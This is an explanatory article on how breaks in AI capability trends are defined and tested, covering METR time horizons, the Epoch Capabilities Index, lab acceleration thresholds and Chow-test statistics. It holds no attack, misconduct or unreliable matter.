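# Breaks in the trend of AI capability growth: how they are defined and whether they speed progress up or slow it down

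## Doubling times and the two ways a trend can break

Many measures of progress in artificial intelligence (AI) grow roughly exponentially. Forecasters usually describe this growth by its doubling time, the time a quantity takes to double, and extrapolate by assuming it will stay constant. A trend break is a lasting departure from an earlier growth trend, and it can either speed progress up or slow it down. The standard example is the length of software tasks that AI systems can complete, which doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025 and has reportedly doubled about every four months since 2024.

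When such a trend breaks, is growth more likely to speed up, as in that example, or slow down? Is the answer the same for the abilities of AI systems as for the computing power used to train them, and the same on benchmarks (standardised tests for AI) as in real work?

### Growth rates and doubling times

A quantity that grows exponentially at a rate g has, after a time t, the value y = y₀ × e^(gt), where y₀ is its value at the start. Taking logarithms of both sides gives ln y = ln y₀ + gt. That is the equation of a straight line, and its slope is the growth rate. Hence the habit of drawing AI trends on a logarithmic scale, where each step up the axis multiplies (1 minute, 10 minutes, 100 minutes) instead of adding. Setting y equal to twice y₀ and solving for t gives the doubling time:

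doubling time = ln 2 / growth rate ≈ 0.693 / growth rate

A doubling time of seven months corresponds to a growth rate of 0.099 a month, or a factor of about 3.3 a year. At four months, the rate is 0.173 a month and the yearly factor is 8. Dividing the later rate by the earlier one gives the slope ratio, here 1.75, which is above 1 if growth sped up and below 1 if it slowed. Slope ratios are safer to use than differences in doubling time, because doubling time is inversely proportional to the growth rate. Cutting the doubling time from seven months to four multiplies the growth rate by 1.75, but cutting it by another three months, from four to one, quadruples the rate.

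### Time horizon, capabilities index and training compute

The task-length trend comes from METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, had skilled professionals attempt a set of 170 tasks, mostly in software, that ranged from one second to 30 hours, and took the average time of the successful attempts as the length of the task. (For a minority of tasks they had to rely on estimates.) They then ran each AI about eight times on every task and fitted an S-shaped curve to its successes and failures:

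probability of success = σ(β × (ln h − ln t))

Here t is the human time for the task, σ(x) stands for 1/(1 + e^(−x)), and the fit supplies h and β for each AI. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and the probability is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon, the length of task, measured in skilled-human time, that the AI has a 50% chance of completing. The 80% horizon is where the same curve passes through 0.8, which is h divided by 4^(1/β). In these data it was four to six times shorter, so an AI with a 50% horizon of an hour would have an 80% horizon of 10 to 15 minutes. The doubling times hardly differed (207 days for the 50% horizon, 204 for the 80%), so the two trends are nearly parallel lines on a logarithmic scale.

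A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take a person, not how long the AI works; on tasks it completes, the AI is typically several times faster. Nor does the AI have an even chance on every two-hour task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, an OpenAI model with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The level of the horizon is also uncertain. METR (2026) put the error on a single model at about a factor of two in each direction, and found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use. Kwa and colleagues trust the slope of the trend more than any one point, because an error that multiplies every model's horizon by the same factor moves the whole line up or down without changing its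 slope. The slope is least reliable at the recent end of the line, where a new break would appear, since METR marks anything above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research institute Epoch AI, combines each model's results on many benchmarks into a single score. This allows comparisons over longer periods than one benchmark can cover, since models soon score near the maximum and the harder test that replaces it has a different scale. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which sets out the method, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) assume that a model's score on a benchmark is σ(α × (C − D)), where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α measures how sharply scores rise on that benchmark. Because many models have taken overlapping sets of tests, a single fit can place all of them on a common scale. Theirs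 used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The fit does not use release dates, but the frontier series, which includes only models that set a new record when released, still rose nearly linearly, by 0.55 units a year.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Because it is a count, its doubling time can be calculated without a statistical model of ability. It measures an input to AI systems, while the other two measures track outputs. Kwa and colleagues estimate that the compute behind leading language models grew at least 10,000-fold between GPT-2 in 2019 and early 2025, which is about thirteen doublings. Ho and colleagues relate compute to capability with the equation C = k ln F + b, where C is capability, F is training compute and b is the quality of the algorithms. With their average k of 0.168, each doubling of compute adds about 0.12 units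 of capability, and better algorithms add about 0.3 units a year at fixed compute. A slowdown in compute growth would therefore slow capability growth by a smaller proportion. If the doubling time of compute went from six months to twelve, the slope ratio would be 0.5 for compute but about 0.78 for capability. These figures are rough, since estimates of k range from 0.12 to 0.20 across three families of models. The calculation also assumes that algorithms would keep improving at the same pace with less compute for experiments, which may not be true.

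### Level shifts and slope changes

A trend can break through a level shift, which is a one-off jump or drop, or a slope change, which is a change in the growth rate. In an invented example, an AI time horizon starts at 60 minutes and doubles every seven months, so after 28 months it has doubled four times and reached 16 hours. If a new training method doubles the horizon at the start and growth then continues at the old rate, this is a level shift, and the horizon reaches 32 hours after 28 months. If the doubling time instead falls from seven months to four at the start, this is a slope change, and the horizon doubles seven times in the same period to reach 128 hours.

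| Months after the break | No break | Level shift (one extra doubling) | Slope change (seven months to four) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 hour | 2 hours | 1 hour |
| 14 | 4 hours | 8 hours | 11 hours |
| 28 | 16 hours | 32 hours | 128 hours |
| 56 | 256 hours | 512 hours | 16,384 hours |

On a logarithmic scale, the level shift appears as a step between two parallel lines, and the slope change appears as a kink. Both can also go downward. If the doubling time had lengthened from seven months to fourteen, the horizon would have been only 4 hours after 28 months.

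In a forecast, a level shift brings every later milestone forward by the same amount, here seven months, while a slope change brings more distant milestones forward by more. A horizon of 167 hours, about one month of a person's working time, arrives after 52 months without a break, 45 with the level shift and 30 with the slope change. In an early version of their paper, Kwa and colleagues did the same calculation for a real system, OpenAI's o1, starting from a horizon of 39 minutes and a doubling time of 218 days. They put the one-month horizon about 4.8 years away. Halving the starting horizon would have delayed it by 0.6 years, and doubling the doubling time would have delayed it by another 4.8 years.

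The two kinds of break are hard to tell apart early on. In the invented series, the level shift is ahead for the first nine months, and the lines cross at a horizon of about five hours. A forecaster who measured one new model at that point could not tell which break had occurred, and might not be sure that any had, because METR's error on a single model is about one doubling. Real gains also rarely arrive all at once. If developers adopt a new method over a year or so, the jump is spread out and looks like a slope change while it lasts. Kwa and colleagues noted that the faster growth of 2024 and 2025 might have been a one-time boost of this kind, from the first efforts to train models to act over many steps, though they thought it more likely that such training would raise the growth rate.

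### Breaks depend on the assumed curve

All of this assumes that the old trend was exponential. A break is a departure from some curve, so whether the data contain a break can depend on which curve they are compared with.

If the first doubling takes ten months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before it (9 months, 8.1, 7.3 and so on), growth is superexponential, meaning that its doubling time keeps shrinking. On a logarithmic scale, it bends smoothly upward. An analyst who fits one straight line to the first four doublings and another to the next four will find that the average doubling time drops from 8.6 months to 5.6. The analyst would report a slope ratio of about 1.5 and a breakpoint (the date at which the fitted trend changes) in month 34, even though growth did not change abruptly then. The forecast would also be wrong, because the second line implies that doublings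 will go on taking 5.6 months, whereas the next one on the true curve takes 4.3. The reverse error is just as easy to make. A curve that is bending toward a ceiling looks exponential in its early part, so a straight line fitted there will later seem to break downward.

METR's data do not settle which curve is right. Kwa and colleagues found that an exponential fitted the horizons of eleven frontier models very well (R² of at least 0.96, where 1 is a perfect fit), while a straight line on an ordinary scale and a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date, both fitted poorly. They did not rule out gentler superexponential curves, which include the exponential as a special case and so can never fit worse, but argued that eleven points are too few to justify the extra parameters. That is a sound reason to prefer the simpler curve, but it is weak evidence that growth is really exponential.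 Moss (2026), in *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, reanalysed later METR data and found that four shapes for the logarithm of the horizon fitted equally well, including a straight line (exponential growth) and an upward-bending quadratic. These two gave different 95% intervals for the date at which the horizon passes 125 years of human work, mid-2031 to late 2033 for the straight line and mid-2028 to early 2032 for the quadratic. There is also a theoretical argument for some upward bend. Kwa and colleagues point out that an AI able to do every task a human expert can, of whatever length, would have an infinite horizon, which an exponential cannot reach in finite time.

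The vertical scale raises a similar problem, because a doubling time makes sense only for a quantity with a true zero, such as minutes or arithmetic operations, and the ECI has none. Ho and colleagues note that their fit stays the same if a constant is added to every capability and difficulty, or if the whole scale is stretched and α adjusted to match. They set the zero by convention at the difficulty of an older benchmark, WinoGrande. On that scale GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65, or 1.66 times as much. Adding 10 to both scores lowers the ratio to 1.09 but leaves the gap at 1.05, so the index has a slope in units per year but no doubling time of its own. To obtain one, Ho and colleagues matched capability scores to METR's time horizons and found that horizon ≈ e^(3.69C − 4.58). By this formula, a rise of 0.55 units a year multiplies the horizon by 7.6 annually, a doubling time of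 about four months, although their main text gives about five. A slope ratio needs no such conversion, because shifting the scale changes neither the slope before a break nor the slope after it, and stretching the scale multiplies both by the same factor. A slope ratio on the ECI can therefore be compared with one for the logarithm of the time horizon.

Equal steps in the logarithm of minutes may be unequal steps in ability, even though minutes have a true zero. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AIs, allowing a flexible relation between a task's difficulty for AIs and the time it takes humans. Difficulty rose steadily with the logarithm of human time over most of the range, but barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 was therefore much easier than going from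 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold jumps and cover the same distance on a logarithmic chart. If the underlying ability of a series of models rose at a constant pace, their true horizon would grow faster across this flat stretch and then slow down, with no break in ability. METR's published figures happen to largely avoid this problem. They assume a straight-line relation between difficulty and the logarithm of human time, so they follow the paper's estimates of underlying ability almost exactly (an R² of 0.996), and more closely than they follow the corrected horizons. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. But the longest tasks in the set take people about 30 hours, and there is no prior reason to expect longer tasks to follow the same line. A flat or steep stretch beyond that point would bend the horizon trend even if AI ability kept rising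 at the same pace.

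## How forecasters and AI developers define a trend break

A slope ratio compares a measure's growth rates in two periods. To define a trend break with this ratio, forecasters and AI developers must also choose how far from 1 it has to be and how long the new rate has to last. They must decide whether unreleased models count and whether the cause matters. These choices depend on the purpose of the definition. A forecaster needs one that lets someone later judge whether a forecast was right. An AI developer wants early warning that its own systems are speeding up research, and may accept a vaguer test to get it.

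### Definitions in use

Soon after OpenAI released GPT-5, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, ran a pilot survey about a possible speed-up. The respondents were eight specialists in AI forecasting and ten "superforecasters", people with an exceptional record of accurate predictions. They estimated how likely effective compute was to grow, in some two-year period before 2029, by at least the factor it had grown from the beginning of 2018 to the beginning of 2024. That would be a slope ratio of at least 3, because six years of growth would happen in two.

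Effective compute counts better algorithms as if they were extra computing power. To compare an older model with a newer one, METR imagined a team that had only the algorithms available when the older model was built and about three months to adapt them to a larger scale. The gain in effective compute is the factor by which that team would have to increase its compute to match the newer model. For example, doubling compute and switching to algorithms that need half as much for the same performance gives a fourfold gain. It is hard to judge when two models perform equally well. Researchers have often compared how accurately models predict text, but this misses the gains from later stages of training, including those behind reasoning models. The survey instead used a hypothetical panel of experts who would compare the models' economic value. This is closer to what the survey was meant to measure,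 but people could easily disagree about what the panel would conclude.

METR's summary does not quite match the question. METR describes the event as a ">3X increase in the rate of AI progress", with each year bringing as much progress as the three recent years from before ChatGPT to GPT-5. The question uses 2018 to 2024 as the baseline, so the two versions agree only if effective compute grew equally fast in both periods. METR also presents the event as a result of automated AI research, but a surge in spending on chips would satisfy the question too.

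Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, makes the cause part of its definition. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, and version 3.4, in force since July 2026, includes a threshold for automated research and development (R&D). Models can reach it in two ways. One is to be able to replace all of the company's research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost. The other is "dramatic acceleration", for which Anthropic sets two conditions:

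- The company must "observe or expect double the rate of progress in AI aggregate capabilities". It compares this rate both with the one it would expect and with the fastest it has observed over at least three model generations, in each case without significant AI contributions to the research.
- It must be plausible that the doubling is "substantially attributable to the automation of research and/or engineering", as opposed to more staff, more compute or higher general productivity, so that a continuing trend would probably bring still greater acceleration.

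Doubling the rate means making two years of baseline progress in one. Anthropic gives the example of a normal year in which compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple, for a combined ninefold gain. At double the rate, the gain would be about 81-fold (9 × 9) rather than 18-fold, because doubling the slope of the trend squares the yearly factor.

Anthropic has reworded this threshold repeatedly. In March 2025 the threshold was met if the effective training compute of the world's most capable model grew as much in one year as in two average years between early 2018 and early 2024. The company put that average at roughly 35-fold a year, so the threshold was about 1,000-fold (35² is 1,225). On the same estimate, the threefold speed-up in the METR survey would require growth of about 43,000-fold a year. Version 3.0, of February 2026, kept the 2018–2024 baseline but defined the threshold as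 AI compressing two years of progress into one. Anthropic (2026) later acknowledged that readers could take this to mean either faster progress in AI capabilities or twice the productivity of its researchers, and Version 3.1 specified capabilities.

The two readings differ widely. If compute in Anthropic's example keeps tripling each year, algorithms have to contribute a factor of 27 to reach 81, which is three normal years of algorithmic progress. Researchers also need compute to test their ideas, as Cotra (2026) points out in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. In a simple model where labour and experimental compute matter equally, algorithmic progress at fixed compute rises with the square root of labour, so researchers would have to work nine times as fast to triple it. Cotra's range is four to nine times, which she raises to perhaps ten, with much uncertainty, because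 each improvement makes the next one harder to find. By the same formulas, doubling researchers' productivity would multiply the overall rate of progress by only about 1.2.

Under version 3.4, a constant or slowing rate of progress does not meet Anthropic's threshold, however much AI contributes. For example, if ideas became harder to find, progress might fall to half its old rate without AI, but AI tools could bring it back up. Progress would then be twice as fast as it would be without AI, but no faster than before. Anthropic excludes such cases because the two forces might go on cancelling each other out. Its threshold is meant for a feedback loop in which AI progress feeds further acceleration, and a constant rate is poor evidence of one.

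OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 has a "Critical" level for AI self-improvement, which can be reached in two ways. Developers could build a research agent better than any human scientist, or AI could produce a generation's worth of model improvement, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 to its o3, in a fifth of the time that comparable progress took in 2024, and keep up that pace for several months. The second way implies a slope ratio of 5. A model reaches the lower "High" level if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of 2025 has a level for accelerated AI research, which applies when developers have used a model to speed up AI development and progress has become substantially faster than historical rates. A separate level covers models that could fully automate the work of a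 research team.

Full automation of AI research and a break in the trend of AI progress are different events, so they need separate tests. In its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR objected that the company's argument overlooked the possibility of substantial acceleration before AI research is fully automated. A company might also automate most of its research tasks and see only a modest change in its trend. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) treats the extent of automation and its effect on progress as separate quantities, partly because compute shortages and the difficulty of fitting AI into existing work could dampen the effect.

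AI Impacts, a research group that has looked for sudden progress in the history of many technologies, measures a level shift by dividing the size of the jump by the previous rate of progress. This gives the number of years of ordinary progress that happened at once, and the group looks for jumps of at least ten years. The same jump counts for fewer years if the technology was already improving quickly. A tenfold jump equals 33 years of progress if the quantity had been doubling every ten years, but less than two years if it had been doubling every seven months. A jump in AI could therefore be very large in absolute terms and still fall far short of ten years.

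| Definition | Measure | Baseline | Size of break | How long it must last | Must AI be the cause? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Forecasting Research Institute | Effective compute | Early 2018 to early 2024 | Slope ratio of at least 3 | Two years | No |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Aggregate AI capabilities | Expected rate and fastest extended rate, both without significant AI contributions | Slope ratio of 2 | No minimum; an expected doubling is enough | Plausibly, to a substantial degree |
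| OpenAI, Critical level | Time taken by a generation of model improvement | 2024 | Slope ratio of 5 | Several months | Yes |
| Google DeepMind, accelerated research | AI progress | Historical rates | "Substantial" | Not specified | Yes |
| AI Impacts | Best performance of a technology | Its own previous trend | Jump worth at least ten years | No minimum | No |

The required duration can matter as much as the ratio. If progress ran at five times its old rate for four months and then returned to normal, it would average 2.3 times the old rate over one year and 1.7 times over two. That episode would arguably meet OpenAI's test but fall well short of the threefold rise over two years in the METR survey.

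None of the five definitions covers a slowdown. This is reasonable for companies worried about progress outrunning their safety work, and for a historical search for sudden advances. But a fall in AI progress to a third of its old rate would not meet any of the definitions, so a count of the events that do meet them would be biased toward faster progress.

### The same data under different definitions

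METR spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic in the autumn of 2026 and published its estimates in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). They show how much the answer to whether a trend has broken can depend on the definition. The main measure was the AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which also covers unreleased models. According to a passage quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, these scores have grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason. It attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI, though with great uncertainty, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

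AI's share of the speedup can be expressed as its own slope ratio. Growth at 1.9 times the old rate is an increase of 0.9, and 80% of that is 0.72, so AI alone would have raised the rate to about 1.7 times its old level. This is rough because METR's 80% refers to October 2026, while the 1.9 covers the whole period since October 2025. Two other choices of which models to include also give a ratio below 1.9. An earlier Anthropic estimate, without the newest unreleased models, was 1.7. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR found 1.4 when it included models from all developers.

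| Version of the estimate | Slope ratio | At least 1.5? | At least 2? | At least 3? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, including the newest unreleased ones | 1.9 | Yes | Narrowly not | No |
| Without the newest unreleased models | 1.7 | Yes | No | No |
| Only the part due to AI | 1.7 | Yes | No | No |
| All developers' models | 1.4 | No | No | No |

These are point estimates, and the interval around 1.9 extends well above 2. METR's overall judgement was that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that a true figure of 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising. This evidence would not satisfy someone who required AI alone to double the rate of progress. Anthropic's wording is more lenient on this point, since it requires only that the total rate doubles and that AI is plausibly a substantial part of the reason. METR compared the past year with March 2024 to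 October 2025, and cautioned that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. Anthropic's policy sets a stricter baseline, requiring a doubling of the fastest extended rate the company has seen without significant help from AI. If that rate was 1.3 times METR's baseline, for example, a slope ratio of 2 on METR's figures would be only about 1.5 on Anthropic's terms. Cotra nevertheless thinks the threshold has already been crossed, while Anthropic has said it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

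Unreleased models can also change which kind of break appears in the data. Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone were compatible with a level shift, meaning a single step up at Claude Mythos followed by growth at the old rate. He thinks only a faster slope fits once the internal models are added. Outsiders are at a disadvantage because they usually see such models months later or never.

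The cause is harder still to check from outside. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR accepted that a wave of hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration, but did not think these could explain why it had lasted. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so the public has to take much of this on trust. Chan and colleagues propose that companies track how researchers divide their time, how many researchers they employ, and how much of their R&D spending goes to capital, which would at least show whether machines are taking over work from people. But attributing a change in the trend to AI also requires an estimate of how fast progress would have been without it, which no benchmark can provide. Public forecasting questions are therefore easier to settle if they leave out the cause.

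### A forecasting question that treats both directions alike

A question about the next year might read as follows:

> *Compared with its average growth rate in 2025 and 2026, will the frontier of the Epoch Capabilities Index in 2027 grow more than 1.5 times as fast (a speed-up), less than 0.67 times as fast (a slowdown), or at a rate in between (no break)?*

To settle the question, forecasters need a rule for the frontier's level. One option is to average, over every day from October to December, the highest score of any model publicly available by that day. Growth in 2027 is the rise in this level from the end of 2026 to the end of 2027, and the baseline is half the rise from the end of 2024 to the end of 2026. All scores should come from the version of the index that Epoch AI publishes on 31 March 2028, so that late test results count and a change of scale cannot create a break. If no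 such version exists, the question is void.

Suppose the levels on the scale that Ho and colleagues used were 2.30 at the end of 2024, 3.40 at the end of 2026 and 4.30 at the end of 2027. Baseline growth would be 0.55 a year and growth in 2027 would be 0.90, giving a slope ratio of 1.64, which would count as a speed-up. Growth of less than 0.37 in 2027 would count as a slowdown.

The bounds are symmetric as ratios, since 0.67 is 1 divided by 1.5. If a quantity had been doubling every six months, they would correspond to doubling times of four and nine months. They are less symmetric in months of progress. A speed-up requires at least 18 months of progress at the old rate within a year, and a slowdown at most eight. Losing four months of progress to delayed releases could therefore produce an apparent slowdown, while an apparent speed-up would take six extra months of progress. Averaging over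 three months reduces this problem but does not remove it, because one major model slipping into the following year could still change the answer.

The time horizon would be a more intuitive measure, but it is least reliable for the most capable models, and a change in METR's tasks could be mistaken for a change in AI. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November update, reports that the capabilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure. METR's updated task set includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). That should make future measurements more useful, but a slope ratio comparing horizons from the old and new tasks would be hard to interpret. Epoch's index also changes as new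 benchmarks are added, though refitting all models together reduces the problem.

The question does not cover the cause of a break or any model the public cannot use, so if companies held back their best systems for safety reasons, the answer could be a slowdown even as progress inside the companies sped up. It also does not measure work that benchmarks capture poorly. In METR's update, staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, as Newsroom America reports. AI's ability to make such judgements might break from its trend much earlier or later than the index does.

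One year is also too short to tell a level shift from a slope change. A single jump worth a little over six months of progress would push the ratio for 2027 above 1.5 even if growth then returned to normal. Asking the question again for 2028, with 2025 and 2026 still as the baseline, would help because the ratio should return to about 1 after a level shift but stay high after a slope change.

Comparing growth only with the previous two years can also miss gradual change. If forecasters asked a new question every year and always made this comparison, a growth rate that fell by 20% a year would never count as a slowdown. Each year's rate would be 0.71 times the average of the previous two, just inside the bound, even though the rate would halve in a little over three years. A growth rate that rose by 25% a year would also go undetected, because each year's rate would be about 1.39 times the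 average of the previous two. Using a fixed baseline as well as a moving one would catch both.

### Three senses of skew

The skew of trend breaks, meaning whether they lean upward or downward, can refer to how often breaks go each way, how large they are, or how they affect the level that the growing quantity eventually reaches. The direction of the skew can depend on which of these is measured.

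Skew in direction can be measured by counting speed-ups and slowdowns, provided that the bounds are reciprocals, as with 1.5 and 0.67. Skew in size can be measured fairly with the logarithm of the slope ratio, because a doubling and a halving of the growth rate then have equal and opposite values. Suppose a trend has three speed-ups with a slope ratio of 1.2 each and then one slowdown with a ratio of 0.4. A count of the breaks would suggest that progress tends to accelerate, but multiplying the ratios gives 0.69, so growth ends up about 30% slower than it began.

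Compounding growth skews forecasts of the level reached. A forecaster might think a quantity is equally likely to double every 2, 4 or 6 months. These doubling times are symmetric around 4 months, but after a year the quantity would have grown 64-fold, 8-fold or 4-fold. The average is about 25-fold, about three times the middle value.

Part of the gap arises because growth rates are inversely proportional to doubling times. The three cases give 6, 3 and 2 doublings a year, an average of 3.7, which would produce about 13-fold growth instead of 8-fold. Compounding accounts for the rest, since each extra doubling adds more than the one before. Using symmetric slope ratios gives a similar result. Doubling times of 2, 4 and 8 months have slopes 2, 1 and 0.5 times that of the middle case and produce 64-fold, 8-fold and 2.8-fold growth in a year, which again averages about 25-fold.

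The same beliefs about doubling times look balanced in a forecast of when AI will reach a given level, but strongly tilted upward in a forecast of how far it will get in a year. In the original example, the quantity reaches 64 times its starting value after 12, 24 or 36 months, which are evenly spaced, as the doubling times are.

This skew is not evidence that speed-ups are more common or larger than slowdowns, because it arises even when forecasters consider the two equally likely and equally large. It can also reverse if growth reaches a limit. If the quantity in the example could grow at most tenfold, the three outcomes would be 10, 8 and 4, and their average, 7.3, would be below the middle value.

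## Statistical tests for a change in the growth rate

Counting breaks in each direction makes sense only if the breaks are real. Even if AI ability grew at a constant rate, measurement errors would make growth look faster in some periods than in others. Statistical tests therefore compare the observed change in slope with the changes that noise alone would produce. Those changes can be large because series of leading AI models often have only 10 to 20 points.

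### Three models from METR's table

METR's table of January 2026 puts the 50% time horizon at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. These models came out on 14 March 2023, 24 February 2025 and 24 November 2025, according to the model list in Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. The doubling time between any two of them is:

doubling time = days between releases / log₂(later horizon / earlier horizon)

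From GPT-4 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the horizon grew about 17-fold in 713 days, or 4.1 doublings at 174 days each. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.5, it grew 5.3-fold in 273 days, or 2.4 doublings at 113 days each. Dividing 174 by 113 gives a slope ratio of about 1.5, which looks like a clear speed-up.

The horizons are uncertain, however. METR's 95% intervals are 32 to 106 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 170 to 729 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. The doubling time between the two models was about 60 days if the true values were 32 and 729 minutes, and about 400 days if they were 106 and 170. Either extreme requires two large errors in opposite directions, so this range is not a confidence interval. If the errors were independent and normally distributed on a logarithmic scale, a 95% interval would run from about 70 to 260 days, which still includes the earlier 174. The true interval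 is probably narrower, because all the models attempt the same tasks, and errors they share largely cancel out of the growth rate.

An error in the middle model does the most damage, since it changes both slopes in opposite directions. With the other two horizons fixed, the slope ratio would be 2.7 if Claude 3.7 Sonnet's true horizon were 32 minutes, and 0.85 if it were 106. The choice of middle model matters just as much:

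| Middle model | Days per doubling before | Days per doubling after | Slope ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | 174 | 113 | 1.54 |
| o3 (April 2025) | 149 | 158 | 0.94 |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 148 | 188 | 0.79 |

Moving the split by seven weeks, from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to o3, turns a speed-up into a slight slowdown. The ratio also depends on the tasks. On METR's previous set, the original three models had horizons of 5.4, 56 and 289 minutes, which would give a ratio of 1.8 instead of 1.5. GPT-4's horizon also lies in the range where Nguyen and Fithian found that longer tasks are hardly any harder for AI. Their corrected fits moved some horizons in the 2-to-15-minute range outside METR's 95% intervals, so a slope that starts in this range is less reliable than one that starts above it.

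### One line or two

Three points cannot settle whether growth changed, because two segments that meet at the middle point pass through all three exactly and leave no errors from which to judge the noise. With more models, an analyst can fit a single line to the whole series and compare it with a pair of lines:

one line: ln y = a + gt

two lines: ln y = a₁ + g₁t before the breakpoint, and ln y = a₂ + g₂t from the breakpoint onward

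Here y is the growing quantity, t is the release date, and g₂/g₁ is the slope ratio. For an index such as the ECI, the score itself replaces ln y. The residuals are the vertical distances between the data and the fitted line, and the usual fitting method minimizes the sum of their squares. This minimum sum is S₁ for a fit with one line and S₂ for a fit with two.

S₂ can never be larger than S₁, because a pair of lines can always reproduce the single line by using the same coefficients on both sides, as *Detecting acceleration in global mean temperature using supralinear trends* (2026) points out for climate data. A better fit is therefore evidence of a break only if the improvement is larger than noise would usually produce.

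Two separate lines also allow a jump at the breakpoint, so they can fit better because of a level shift, a slope change or both. An analyst who wants to isolate a slope change can make the lines meet:

ln y = a + gt + d × max(0, t − τ)

The last term is zero until the breakpoint τ and then adds d to the slope, so the slope ratio is (g + d)/g. But if there was a jump, this version will fit it as a steeper slope, at least while there are few models after the break.

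### The Chow test and the search for a date

The economist Gregory Chow proposed the standard test for comparing the two fits in 1960. For n data points, its statistic is:

F = [(S₁ − S₂) / 2] / [S₂ / (n − 4)]

The numerator of F is the reduction in squared error per extra parameter (a second level and a second slope). The denominator is the remaining squared error divided by the number of data points minus the four fitted parameters. If growth never changed, F should usually be close to 1. With 17 models, it would exceed 3.8 only 5% of the time, if the errors are independent and normal and the analyst fixed the break date before looking at the data.

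Analysts of AI progress rarely know the date of a break in advance. They usually calculate F at every possible breakpoint, leaving a few models on each side, and choose the date with the largest value. This is a reasonable way to locate a break, but it makes the usual 5% threshold of 3.8 far too lenient, because each extra date is another chance to exceed it by luck. With twelve candidate dates and independent tests, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 46%. Neighbouring dates share most of their data, so the true rate is lower, but still well above 5%.

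To account for the search for a break date, the analyst repeats that search on thousands of artificial series that have noise but no break. The analyst makes each series by adding residuals, drawn at random from the real ones, to the single fitted line. The results show how large the biggest F tends to be by chance. The p-value is the share of artificial series whose biggest F is at least as large as the real one.

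This accounts for the choice of date but not the curve. *Detecting acceleration in global mean temperature using supralinear trends* proves that if the true trend bends smoothly upward, for example as a quadratic, the probability that a break test rejects a single straight line approaches 1 as data accumulate. The same would happen with superexponential growth, which curves upward on a logarithmic scale. A tiny p-value is therefore good evidence that the growth rate was not constant, but much weaker evidence that it changed on a particular date.

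### TasteVal and the break of December 2025

In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) applied this procedure to AI systems' ability to do research. Their benchmark has eight open-ended AI research tasks, such as choosing training data for a language model. The AI under test designs the experiments and interprets the results, while a second AI, the same for every participant, writes and runs the code. This separates judgement about experiments from programming skill. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, at least two per task, and the best human attempt on each task served as the baseline.

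The main measure is the compute multiplier, the computing time the expert baseline needs to reach a given score divided by the time the AI needs. If the expert takes 40 hours on a single chip and the AI takes 20, the multiplier is 2. When the two finish with different scores, Jaffe and Sherburn compare them at the lower one. An AI far from human level may never reach the experts' first result, so they compare it with the experts indirectly, through other AIs. The multiplier rose from 0.03 for GPT-4 to 2.30 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

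Jaffe and Sherburn fitted the trend to 17 models that were at the frontier when released. A single line explained 82% of the variance in the logarithm of the multiplier, and two lines, one on each side of the break, explained 96%. Putting these rounded figures into Chow's formula gives an F-statistic of (0.18 − 0.04)/2 divided by 0.04/13, or about 23; the unrounded figures give 26.5. The break fell on 11 December 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5.2. Jaffe and Sherburn ran the same search for a break on 3,000 artificial series that had none, and obtained a p-value below 0.001. The doubling time fell from 14.0 months before the break to 3.0 months after it, which made the second line 4.7 times as steep as the first.

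The error ranges come from a bootstrap, which imitates repeating the study by drawing from its data. Each of 1,000 rounds drew eight tasks at random from the original eight, so that some could appear more than once and others not at all, then drew runs within each task and recalculated every multiplier and both lines. The middle 95% of the results gave doubling times of 6.6 to 54 months before the break and 1.7 to 5.0 months after it. Even if the doubling time went only from 6.6 to 5.0 months, growth would still have sped up.

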